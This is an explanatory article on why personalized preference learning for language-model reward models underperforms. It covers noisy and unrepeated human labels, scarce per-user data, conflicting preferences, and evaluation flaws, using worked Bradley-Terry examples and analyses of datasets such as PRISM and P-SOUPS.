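# Why personalized preference learning underperforms: noisy labels, scarce data, conflicting preferences and flawed evaluation

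## What personalized preference learning is

Personalized preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model, or the model that scores its answers, to predict what each user prefers. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF usually pools everyone's choices without tracking who made them, while personalized methods link each choice to a name or an anonymous ID and use that link in training.

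Personalized preference learning makes intuitive sense because people differ in the tone, detail and values they want from an assistant. Gains are often large on simulated users, but *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain from the personal part of its model on two large collections of real people's choices.

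### One prompt, two people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the chatbot prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate a conflict of values. One possible reply offers comfort through the user's faith. Another is secular and says that healing takes time. Suppose one user, Ana, picks the faith reply and another, Ben, picks the secular one. Each pick produces a pairwise preference, a record that a person chose one of two answers to the same prompt.

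A reward model gives an answer a number meant to predict how much people like it. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Most work in this area gets from scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the faith reply scores 2 and the secular reply scores 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the faith reply will be chosen about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference between the scores matters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. Choices therefore don't determine how high or low the scores are overall,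 which makes two people's scores hard to compare directly.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each record is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the chosen answer. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for Ana's choice and 1.31 for Ben's.

A pooled model is trained on everyone's preferences together, without information about who gave which. When Ana and Ben disagree about a pair of replies, the model receives the same pair twice with opposite labels. The total penalty is smallest when the two replies score the same, so the model can do no better than chance at predicting which one Ana or Ben prefers.

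Add eight more people, so that seven of the ten want the secular reply. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a pooled model with complete freedom to fit its training data ends up reproducing the vote share. Here that is a probability of 0.7 for the secular reply, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. As a description of the crowd this is correct. But a system that serves the higher-scoring answer will serve the secular one to all ten. If each person's taste is firm, the pooled probability is off by 0.3 for the seven and by 0.7 for the three, and Li and colleagues show that the error for the minority grows as the majority does. (Real reward models do not have complete freedom, and few pairs have ten judges, so the exact vote share is an idealization. The pull toward the majority is not.)

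A personalized model's prediction depends on who is asking. For the same two replies, it could give the faith reply a probability of 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. The usual test is held-out accuracy, the share of preferences kept out of training for which the model gives the person's chosen answer the higher score. On the ten people above, the pooled model reaches 70%, a perfect personalized model 100%, and guessing 50%. The measure ignores confidence, so a prediction of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99.

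*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports this accuracy separately for seen users, whose choices helped train the shared parts of the model, and unseen users, who arrive after that training with a few examples. A system that works only for seen users is of limited use to a product that keeps gaining new customers.

### How the user gets into the model

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the step these methods share as extending r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The methods differ in what they use for u and in how much one person's model can learn from other people's data.

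The simplest approach trains a separate reward model for each person, using only that person's choices. Dong and colleagues note that with enough data this should in theory give the best possible personalization, which makes it a natural benchmark. But each model has to learn from scratch even the preferences that nearly everyone shares. An alternative that needs fewer resources trains a single model and puts the user's ID number before the prompt, and the model has to learn what the number implies.

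Li and colleagues instead learn a user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a person and that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. Their framework, P-RLHF, builds each embedding from a shared part and a personal offset: e(u) = e0 + o(u). The training penalty mixes two terms,

α × (penalty using e(u)) + (1 − α) × (penalty using e0 alone),

and both terms use the same choices. The second keeps e0 useful by itself, so that a newcomer with no history gets roughly what a pooled model would have given. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments. They apply the idea to the language model directly, through direct preference optimization, a method that reads the reward off the language model's own probabilities and so needs no separate reward model. Dong and colleagues test a reward-model version under the name Personalized RM.

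In variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, an encoder reads a few of a person's past choices and produces a probability distribution over a hidden vector z, so the system does not store an entry for each person. The reward model then computes r(x, y, z). Training favours distributions from which the model can predict the person's choices, and penalizes those that differ greatly from a fixed starting distribution. Poddar and colleagues compare deployment to a short survey in which a new user answers two to eight questions. The spread of the encoder's distribution measures uncertainty, so the system can pick the questions that would reduce it most. A successor, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), increases z's influence on the score when a person's choices give a clear signal and reduces it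 when they do not.

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) also starts from a person's examples but doesn't summarize them in a single vector. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, add a separate transformer module to the language model and train it to predict preferences from examples. Each training step takes one group and randomly splits its data into a context part and a target part. The module receives the context with its preference scores and has to predict the scores of the targets. After training on many groups, it can predict a new group's preferences from that group's examples, an approach called meta-learning. The module doesn't change when a new person arrives, because the person's choices become the context. A "group" can be a single individual, though Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with survey answers from US demographic groups and whole countries,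 which are quite different from chatbot answers.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, borrows from recommender systems. It learns a small set of B scoring functions that everyone shares, called a basis, and gives each person a weight for each:

r(x, y, u) = w1(u) × R1(x, y) + … + wB(u) × RB(x, y)

Suppose R1 measures spiritual comfort and R2 measures practical advice. The faith reply scores 2 on R1 and 0 on R2, while the secular reply scores 0 and 1. Ana's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so her total is 1.4 for the faith reply and 0.3 for the secular one, and the model gives the faith reply a probability of 0.75. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so his totals are 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability drops to 0.40. In practice, training finds the scoring functions, and they need not match anything we have a word for. For a new user, Bose and colleagues freeze the basis and fit only the B weights,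 which is a much smaller job than fitting a reward model.

LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and add up to one. With a single scoring function, every user therefore ranks every pair the same way, and the model cannot represent someone who dislikes what that function rewards. Eldagla and colleagues remove this restriction. They also split the weights into a population term and a personal deviation, so one can set all the deviations to zero and measure how much accuracy is lost. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps the weighted basis but argues against treating each person's weights as exactly known, because the system estimates them from little data.

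The last family of methods trains nothing and instead puts information about the user in the prompt, such as a profile, a stated preference for short answers, or examples of earlier choices. Dong and colleagues search a user's history for the three comparisons whose prompts most resemble the new one, add them to the prompt, and ask a language model which answer this user would prefer. The results depend on how well the model draws inferences from examples. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models could do with the same prompt. Li and colleagues argue that people often cannot state their preferences in full, which limits methods that rely on stated preferences and is the reason to learn from choices.

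### Where the preferences come from

Five public datasets carry much of the testing. In two of them no human made the choices.

| Dataset | Who chose | Users | Choices per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4, following one written preference at a time | 6 profiles | 8,239 to 9,356, as Li and colleagues count them |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixtures of 10 reward models | No fixed number | No fixed number; Bose and colleagues drew 45 per seen user |
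| Reddit TL;DR | Hired labellers | 40 with at least 50 labels each | About 4,000 on average, according to Bose and colleagues |
| PRISM | Volunteers from an online panel, paid by the hour | 1,500 | Median 19, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Hired annotators in five countries | 3,603 | Median 67, according to Zhang and colleagues |

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced P-SOUPS in *Personalized Soups*. They chose three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style) and wrote two opposed preferences for each. For expertise, one preference is for answers that an elementary school pupil can follow, and the other is for answers that only a doctoral student in the field would understand. Other preferences include brevity and unfriendly replies. GPT-4 then picked the better of two answers according to one preference at a time, so the labels belong to six single-preference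 profiles. Some descriptions of the dataset count eight users instead, because taking one preference from each dimension gives eight combinations, which Jang and colleagues used for evaluation. Since each profile has an exact opposite, P-SOUPS is a severe test of how a method handles conflicting preferences, but it is unlikely to resemble any real population.

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight answers each from strong models of the time, and scored every answer with 10 existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of weights over those reward models, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of their scores. They draw the weights at random, with one setting that controls how much users differ. At one extreme, each user nearly copies a single reward model, and at the other, all users are much alike. This method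 can produce any number of users, all perfectly consistent. Zollo and colleagues offer these users as a test hard enough for progress on it to be meaningful in other settings, and don't claim that the users behave like people.

PersonalLLM models each user as a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. LoRe makes the same assumption about users in general. A good result for LoRe on PersonalLLM therefore shows that the fitting works when the assumption holds, but it cannot show that real people's preferences follow this formula.

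Reddit TL;DR contains Reddit posts, pairs of short summaries, and labellers' choices between them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected these choices from hired labellers, who marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. On some comparisons, the researchers immediately showed labellers which summary they had chosen themselves and why. They kept only labellers who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with them. This procedure is sensible for measuring summary quality, but it trained away or screened out some of the differences that a personalized model is supposed to find. The dataset does have many labels from a few people, and Dong and colleagues use the five most prolific labellers. Some TL;DR results don't rest on the original labels. In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept the posts and worker IDs but replaced the choices,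 making 70% of workers always prefer the longer summary and 30% the shorter.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and participants born in 75 countries, who were encouraged to discuss values or controversial topics. Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt. The model the participant rated highest then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn that tended to be similar. Participants rated answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. They also filled in a survey, described their values, and wrote instructions for an ideal assistant, so PRISM suits methods that put information about the user in the prompt.

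Researchers have to convert PRISM's slider ratings into pairwise preferences. Unless they set a minimum gap, a rating of 80 against 79 becomes the same record as 90 against 10. The conversion also changes the apparent amount of data. Bose and colleagues trained on fewer than four examples per person from PRISM, while Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 pairs per person for testing alone. Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM has only one annotator per prompt. When two people's choices differ, it is hard to tell whether their tastes differ or they asked about different things.

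The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues collected, addresses that last point because at least 10 people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked one answer out of four. Each pick gives three pairwise preferences, one for the chosen answer over each of the others, so there are more pairs than choices. Eldagla and colleagues used a subset of 200 English-language users who each had at least 50 usable pairs, with a median of 225 pairs per user. Some later papers say the dataset has 15,000 participants, but that figure comes from a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues in the same five countries.

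The answers in Community Alignment are also unusual because Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write several at once that represent diverse values, and added one default answer in the first turn. They had found that when a model writes four answers independently, the answers mostly express the same secular and individualist values. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four leaned toward tradition, and the same was true of an emphasis on security. A dataset built from independently written answers would often not offer Ana the faith reply, so a method would have little data from which to learn that she wanted it.

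### Where the chain can fail

Between Ana's taste and a published accuracy figure lie several steps, and trouble can enter at four places.

Noise can enter with the labels. Ana may choose the other reply next week, and is more likely to if she has no strong view or the two answers barely differ. Simulated users never change their choices in this way. Dong and colleagues could only put a question mark under consistency for Reddit TL;DR, which has human labellers.

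Data is also scarce. Bose and colleagues describe each answer with 4,096 numbers, but the median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons. Every method after the one-model-per-person approach is designed to work around this shortage, mostly by using other people's data.

Learning from other users' data helps when people have similar preferences, but it causes errors when their preferences conflict. If Ana wants the opposite of what most users want, the shared part of the model starts with the wrong predictions for her, and the model has only her few choices to correct them.

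Finally, evaluation can hide these problems. A personalized model may beat a pooled one only because it has learned the common taste better, while its personal part contributes nothing. Held-out accuracy also covers only answers that people have already judged. When the system writes a new answer for Ana, she is no longer there to rate it. Bose and colleagues observe that researchers then rely on automatic judges that tend to favour the majority's preferences.

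## Checking whether a person's labels repeat

If Ana picks one of two replies today and the other next week, a model with a fixed prediction for that pair will get one of her choices wrong, however well it has learned her taste. Repeat agreement, the share of comparisons on which a person makes the same choice when asked again, therefore limits how accurate a personalized model can be. Researchers can measure it directly by giving people the same comparisons twice.

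Researchers rarely do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers that report how well annotators agree with themselves. They found 56 among more than 80,000, and over half of the 56 dealt with machine translation. (Many of the 80,000 involve no labelling at all, but the number is still tiny.)

### Running the test

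The repeated pairs should be drawn at random from the same pool as the model's test data, because unusually easy pairs make people look more consistent than they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many RLHF labels may not reflect genuine preferences, and they explain in detail how to check. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, and at least 15 to 20 items to score individuals. They estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

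That advice suits datasets where a few annotators each label thousands of items. Preference datasets with many users collect far fewer labels from each. The median PRISM participant made 19 choices, so 5% is about one pair. Even with 20 repeats, someone whose true repeat agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55 to 90%. So although repeats can reveal that a person chooses at random, in most datasets they are better for estimating average agreement across all users.

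The delay before repeating an item has to be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that their tastes don't change. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the 56 papers either repeated items within one session or left the interval unclear. They also describe two experiments, one with gaps from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, in which people contradicted themselves more often as the gap grew. Fading memory and changing opinions would each produce that pattern, so there is no obviously correct interval. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items before a repeat, using a different session where possible, and waiting one to two weeks for research-grade data.

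When people label a pair again, they should not see their earlier choices, and the two answers should swap sides at random. Otherwise someone who tends to click on the left will look consistent. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They swapped the patients' sides and also reordered the list of patient features, so that participants were less likely to recognize a repeat.

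The direction of the changes can also help distinguish noise from a shift in the annotator's standard. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) hid 80 repeats among items from research papers that two annotators labelled, with "annoying" as one possible label. One annotator's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. Seven changes in one direction would suggest that the annotator's standard had shifted. Such a shift can be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label social-influence techniques in text before and after a long annotation job, and points out that perfect self-agreement would leave no room for learning.

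*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a consistency check for data without repeated labels. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so preferring C to A creates a cycle and reveals an inconsistency. The check is weak, because a person who picks at random in all three pairs avoids a cycle three times out of four. It also can't find inconsistencies among answers judged together in two of the main datasets, because their labels can't form a cycle. PRISM's slider scores always rank the answers in a set, and Community Alignment records only that the chosen answer beat the other three.

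### What repeat tests have found

The most relevant retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal history. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them returned three days later to judge 75 comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when their original verdict was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

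The test is very small, with only 75 comparisons from ten people. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement would be about 57% to 78%, but it should be wider because so few people made them. The gap between "much" and "slightly" makes sense, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if both kinds of verdict were equally stable.

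For each participant, the researchers kept the 15 of 100 candidate pairs whose answers differed most because of memory. People might be less consistent on ordinary pairs, where the answers are more alike. But switching from a preference to "about the same" would count as a disagreement, which lowers the consistency figure compared with a forced choice. The study's description of the retest doesn't mention swapping the answers' positions.

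Other repeat tests cover different kinds of judgment, but their results are in the same region.

| Test | What people judged | People | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Two chatbot answers | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% repeated |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.2% repeated |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Items from research papers | 2 | Hidden repeats | 76% and 84% repeated |
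| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney patients, three contested pairs | 52 | Up to 10 sessions in 2 weeks | 86 to 88% matched the person's usual choice |

The kidney figures look much better than the rest partly because they use a different measure, stability, which Boerstler and colleagues define as the share of times a person made their own more common choice. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will agree with themselves on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Stability also overstates the consistency of people who choose at random, since the more common side in 20 coin tosses comes up 59% of the time on average.

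On the three uncontested kidney pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, stability was at least 99%. The same people were far less consistent on contested pairs, and only 5 of the 52 chose the same patient every time on every repeated pair. This is a problem for personalized learning, which depends on the pairs that divide people. A repeat test made up mostly of easy pairs would miss this inconsistency.

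### From repeat agreement to an accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given that people do not always repeat their choices. Start with the simplest case. Ana has a true preference on every pair, and each time she answers there is the same chance e, below one half, that she gives the opposite answer. Her two answers agree if neither flips or both do:

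r = (1 − e)² + e²

A perfect predictor names her true preference every time, and it is right whenever her recorded answer didn't flip. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − e. Solving the equation for that quantity gives:

ceiling = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

For r = 0.68, the term under the root is 0.36, its root is 0.6, and the ceiling is 0.80, so each answer has a 20% chance of being flipped. The ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement because a flip in either answer can make the two disagree, which makes disagreement more common than an error in a single answer.

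But noise probably varies from pair to pair. Suppose Ana always gives the same label on 36% of pairs and picks at random on the other 64%. She repeats her label on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 68%. The best predictor also matches her labels on all of the first group and half of the second, so the accuracy ceiling is now only 68%.

The ceiling always lies between these two cases. Let a be the chance that Ana makes her more likely choice on a given pair, a number between 0.5 and 1. The best predictor is right with probability a, and Ana repeats her choice with probability a² + (1 − a)². The first probability exceeds the second by (2a − 1)(1 − a), which is never negative, so the ceiling, which is the average of a over all pairs, is at least r. The ceiling also can't exceed the value from the equal-noise formula. Because a² + (1 − a)² curves upward, variation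 in a between pairs raises repeat agreement when the average a is fixed. More variation therefore means a lower ceiling for a given repeat agreement.

So r = 0.68 puts the ceiling between 68 and 80%. Allowing for the sampling error in the memory study widens the range to roughly 57 to 87%, so a larger retest would narrow it more than a better formula would.

The calculation depends on some assumptions:

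- There are two options, and the two answers are independent once we know the person and the pair. If people remember their first choice, or keep clicking on the same side, r is too high and so is the ceiling.
- Tastes do not change between the two sessions. If they do, r is too low for judging a model that only has to predict choices from the first session.
- Both sessions are equally noisy.
- The predictor knows the person and the pair, but not the person's mood or other passing circumstances that might explain a change.

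The repeat agreement r is only the bottom of the range in which the ceiling could lie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on comparisons with a "much better" verdict, where it reached 72.8% accuracy, and describes this as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. The equal-noise formula puts the top of the range at 84.6%, which would leave the model up to 12 points to gain. The possible gain could be even larger, because the researchers selected these comparisons by how strongly people felt in the first session, so the first answers may be more reliable than the repeats.

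*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) makes a similar comparison using agreement between people. Three experts judged each pair of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their labels. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so a predictor that always chose the majority label would match all three experts on those pairs and two of the three on the rest, or about 86% overall. That figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's label helps decide the majority, but it still shows that a model could exceed 71.4%.

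A very high reliability figure can make each person's labels seem more consistent than they are. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and got almost the same pooled preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. The paper warns that this figure is not a ceiling on performance. Averages over many people can be stable even when each person's labels are erratic, but a personalized model has to predict an individual's preferences.

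### When there may be no preference to repeat

People also answer questions on which they have no view. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this study and related research, and sort answers into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out in the question. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but may not carry over to another occasion. The other two kinds are measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task, and genuine preferences, which may be more or less settled.

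A text-embedding model picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. For the median annotator, the rates were 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

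These rates are a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71 the answers differed, and a preference dataset is supposed to record different scores for different answers. An appendix also lists 43,933 similar pairs at what appears to be the same threshold, with 54.9% of them inconsistent, which doesn't fit with 136 out of 683. The larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers that a participant rated side by side. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four opening answers each, would give up to about 48,000 such pairs. The median of 56.4% seems to come from that pool too.

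The PluriHarms rate has a related problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score the two prompts differently. Those four pairs account for roughly two-thirds of the "inconsistent" cases. The other three pairs are better evidence because they ask for the same thing in different words. On these, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Wording had a large effect in that case, but three pairs are too few to show how common such effects are.

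For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They then judged which kind of response best explained each pair.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM, with one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
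| Measurement artifact | An answer that just repeated the user's prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 57% share of non-attitudes describes the 44 inconsistent cases in the table, not PRISM labels as a whole. The table includes only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it leaves out anyone who rated the same answer consistently. The shares also depend heavily on the coding rules. Under these rules, a greeting offers no plausible basis for a preference, so it is not very informative that all 18 cases with generic content were coded as non-attitudes.

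Even the "Hello" example is limited evidence that pairwise preferences are noisy. The score for a greeting may have depended on the other answers shown beside it. A person can also use the slider differently from day to day without changing which answer they like best. To show whether preferences are stable, a test would need to repeat the choices rather than the ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the pooled result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. The abstract describes this gap as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in the appendix, 17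 prompts changed verdict when panels of five annotators came only from the consistent half. But 11 changed when the panels came only from the inconsistent half, so part of the effect may come from using a different set of people.

A bigger difficulty is that the consistency measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a harm theme with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons as dangerous gets a low inconsistency score, while someone who carefully separates a history question from a request for instructions can get a high one and will also give lower harm ratings on average. The 13-point gap might therefore reflect how strict people's standards are rather than how stable they are.

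Repeat tests can't detect when annotators interpret the instructions differently, a limitation Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still repeat their choices perfectly. A personalized model could learn the difference, but it would only be learning how each person read the instructions.

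### Weak preference, flipped label or inattention

An inconsistent label can still be useful. Random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, treat each choice as the result of stable scores plus fresh random variation. With the one-point gap in scores from the earlier example, Ana would choose her favourite 73% of the time, so she would agree with herself on only 61% of repeats. On this view, her changes of mind show how weak her preference is, and the model should learn from them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this view for many constructed preferences.

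Such a model can't tell indifference from conflict. If Ana chooses the faith reply half the time, she may not care, or she may care a great deal and feel torn. The model scores the two replies equally in both cases, although an assistant might do well to ask her which she wants if she is torn. The model will also treat variation due to wording or position as part of her taste unless the data collection has randomized both.

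Noise-aware training starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a true preference and something corrupted the record. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a flip probability ε to direct preference optimization:

P(recorded choice) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of that choice under the Bradley-Terry model. Earlier methods used one value of ε for the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues estimate ε separately for each pair of answers, using their length, their predictability under the language model, and the gap between their rewards. They alternate between updating this estimate and updating the language model. They also prove that training on the flipped data has the same optimum as training on clean data if the flip probabilities are right.

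That condition is hard to check. A pair with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of ε = 0.25 produces the recorded choice 70% of the time, and so does a pair with p = 0.7 and no flips. If flips happen independently on each occasion, repeating the question won't separate the two cases, because the repeated answers agree 58% of the time in both. The method can tell a firm preference with errors from a weak preference without errors only through its assumptions about which features cause flips.

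The correction poses a particular risk for personalization because it reduces the influence of labels the model considers unlikely. By Xu and colleagues' formula, with ε = 0.2, a choice to which the model gives probability 0.9 keeps 73% of its usual influence on training, while a choice with probability 0.1 keeps only 23%. In a pooled model, many of the low-probability choices come from people who disagree with the majority. The correction could therefore reduce the influence of Ana's firm preference for the faith reply just as it would reduce that of a mistaken label.

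Inattention is the simplest explanation for the inconsistency and must account for some of it. A rating of 47 for an answer that only repeats the prompt looks like careless reading. But the kidney study is evidence that inattention isn't the main cause, at least among people who stayed in the study and passed its attention checks. On the contested pairs, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 otherwise), whereas careless clicking should be fast. They were also less consistent when their estimated priorities scored the two patients similarly, as we would expect if their preferences were weak.

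Their near-perfect stability on uncontested pairs also suggests that they didn't often click at random, because random clicks would have changed their answers there too. A preference dataset can include the same check by repeating a few pairs in which one answer is obviously broken. The check won't catch people who pay attention to easy pairs but give up on hard ones, because their answers change on the same pairs as those of someone with a weak preference.

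## Measuring disagreement and the possible gain

Even if each person's labels were perfectly consistent, a personalized model could beat a pooled one only where people's preferences differ. If Ana and Ben always prefer the same reply, a single score per reply serves them both. It makes sense to measure how often people disagree, and how much personalization could improve on a pooled model's accuracy, before building a personalized model.

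### Four measures of a dataset

Dong and colleagues describe preference datasets with four measures. The first three need several people's choices on the same pairs of answers.

1. **Contested pairs.** Count the pairs on which anyone chose differently from the others.
2. **Highly contested pairs.** Count the pairs on which at least 30% of people went against the majority. With five people this takes two dissenters, and with eight it takes three.
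3. **Agreement with the majority.** Find the majority's choice on every pair, then work out how often each person made it. Someone who scores below 50% is a minority user.
4. **Room for personalization.** Take the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of individual people's choices.

In the earlier example, where three people in ten want the faith reply, the pair is highly contested. If only one in ten wanted it, the pair would be contested, but not highly contested.

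| Dataset | Samples | Users | Contested | Highly contested | Agreement with majority (lowest to highest user) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 179,000 | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | ? |
| PersonalLLM | 333,000 | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 1 |

The P-SOUPS figures follow from its design. Each profile has an exact opposite, and if opposites always choose opposite answers, every vote is a tie and everyone agrees with the "majority" about half the time. A pooled model therefore has almost nothing to learn from this dataset. The 50% rule can identify a lone dissenter but not an even split, so it counts no minority users in P-SOUPS, even though half the profiles want the reverse of what the other half want.

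The eight simulated users in PersonalLLM disagree on most pairs, but the split is rarely close. On 71% of pairs, only one or two users dissent. The user with 33% agreement opposes the majority on the other 67% of pairs, or about three quarters of those with any disagreement. Much of the measured disagreement therefore involves a single reward model.

The amount of disagreement among simulated users also depends on how researchers simulate them. Zollo and colleagues compared their mixtures of reward models with a common alternative, in which one reward model scores answers on behalf of 1,000 written personas. Given the same prompts and answers, a majority of users simulated with the mixtures preferred the same answer on about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas.

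Dong and colleagues conclude that TL;DR offers little to personalize because its human labellers include no minority users and show a narrow range of agreement. That seems right for this dataset, and the way *Learning to summarize from human feedback* collected the labels helps to explain why. Labellers followed a shared rubric that gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to brevity or style, and they discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room. People asked which chatbot answers they personally prefer might disagree much more.

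The consistency column is the weakest part of the table. The value of 1 is exact for PersonalLLM, whose scores are fixed, but closer to an assumption for P-SOUPS, because GPT-4 can answer the same question differently on a second run. For people, Dong and colleagues suggest that consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, citing the range of 0.7 to 0.9 that psychologists consider desirable for Cronbach's alpha. But alpha measures how well the answers to different questions on a test correlate, so an alpha of 0.9 doesn't mean that people repeat 90% of their choices.

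### Noise can look like disagreement

Suppose five people have identical tastes, and each gives the wrong label on a random 20% of pairs. All five labels match only when everyone is right or everyone is wrong, which happens on 33% of pairs (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). The other 67% are contested, and 26% of all pairs are highly contested, with the labels split three to two. On average, each person agrees with the majority 81% of the time. A personalized model could gain nothing from this disagreement, because there are no differences in taste to learn.

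The TL;DR figures (49%, 27% and 81–87%) aren't far from this. If every pair were equally noisy, a flip rate that gives 49% contested pairs would give only 12% highly contested ones instead of 27%, but some pairs are harder than others. Suppose the same five people toss a coin on 40% of pairs and flip only 4% of their labels on the rest. Then 49% of pairs are contested, 26% are highly contested, and average agreement with the majority is 85%. Each person would repeat 75% of their choices, which is ordinary for the repeat tests described earlier.

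So the TL;DR row could have come from five people with no personal tastes or from five people with real differences, and we can't tell which without repeated labels.

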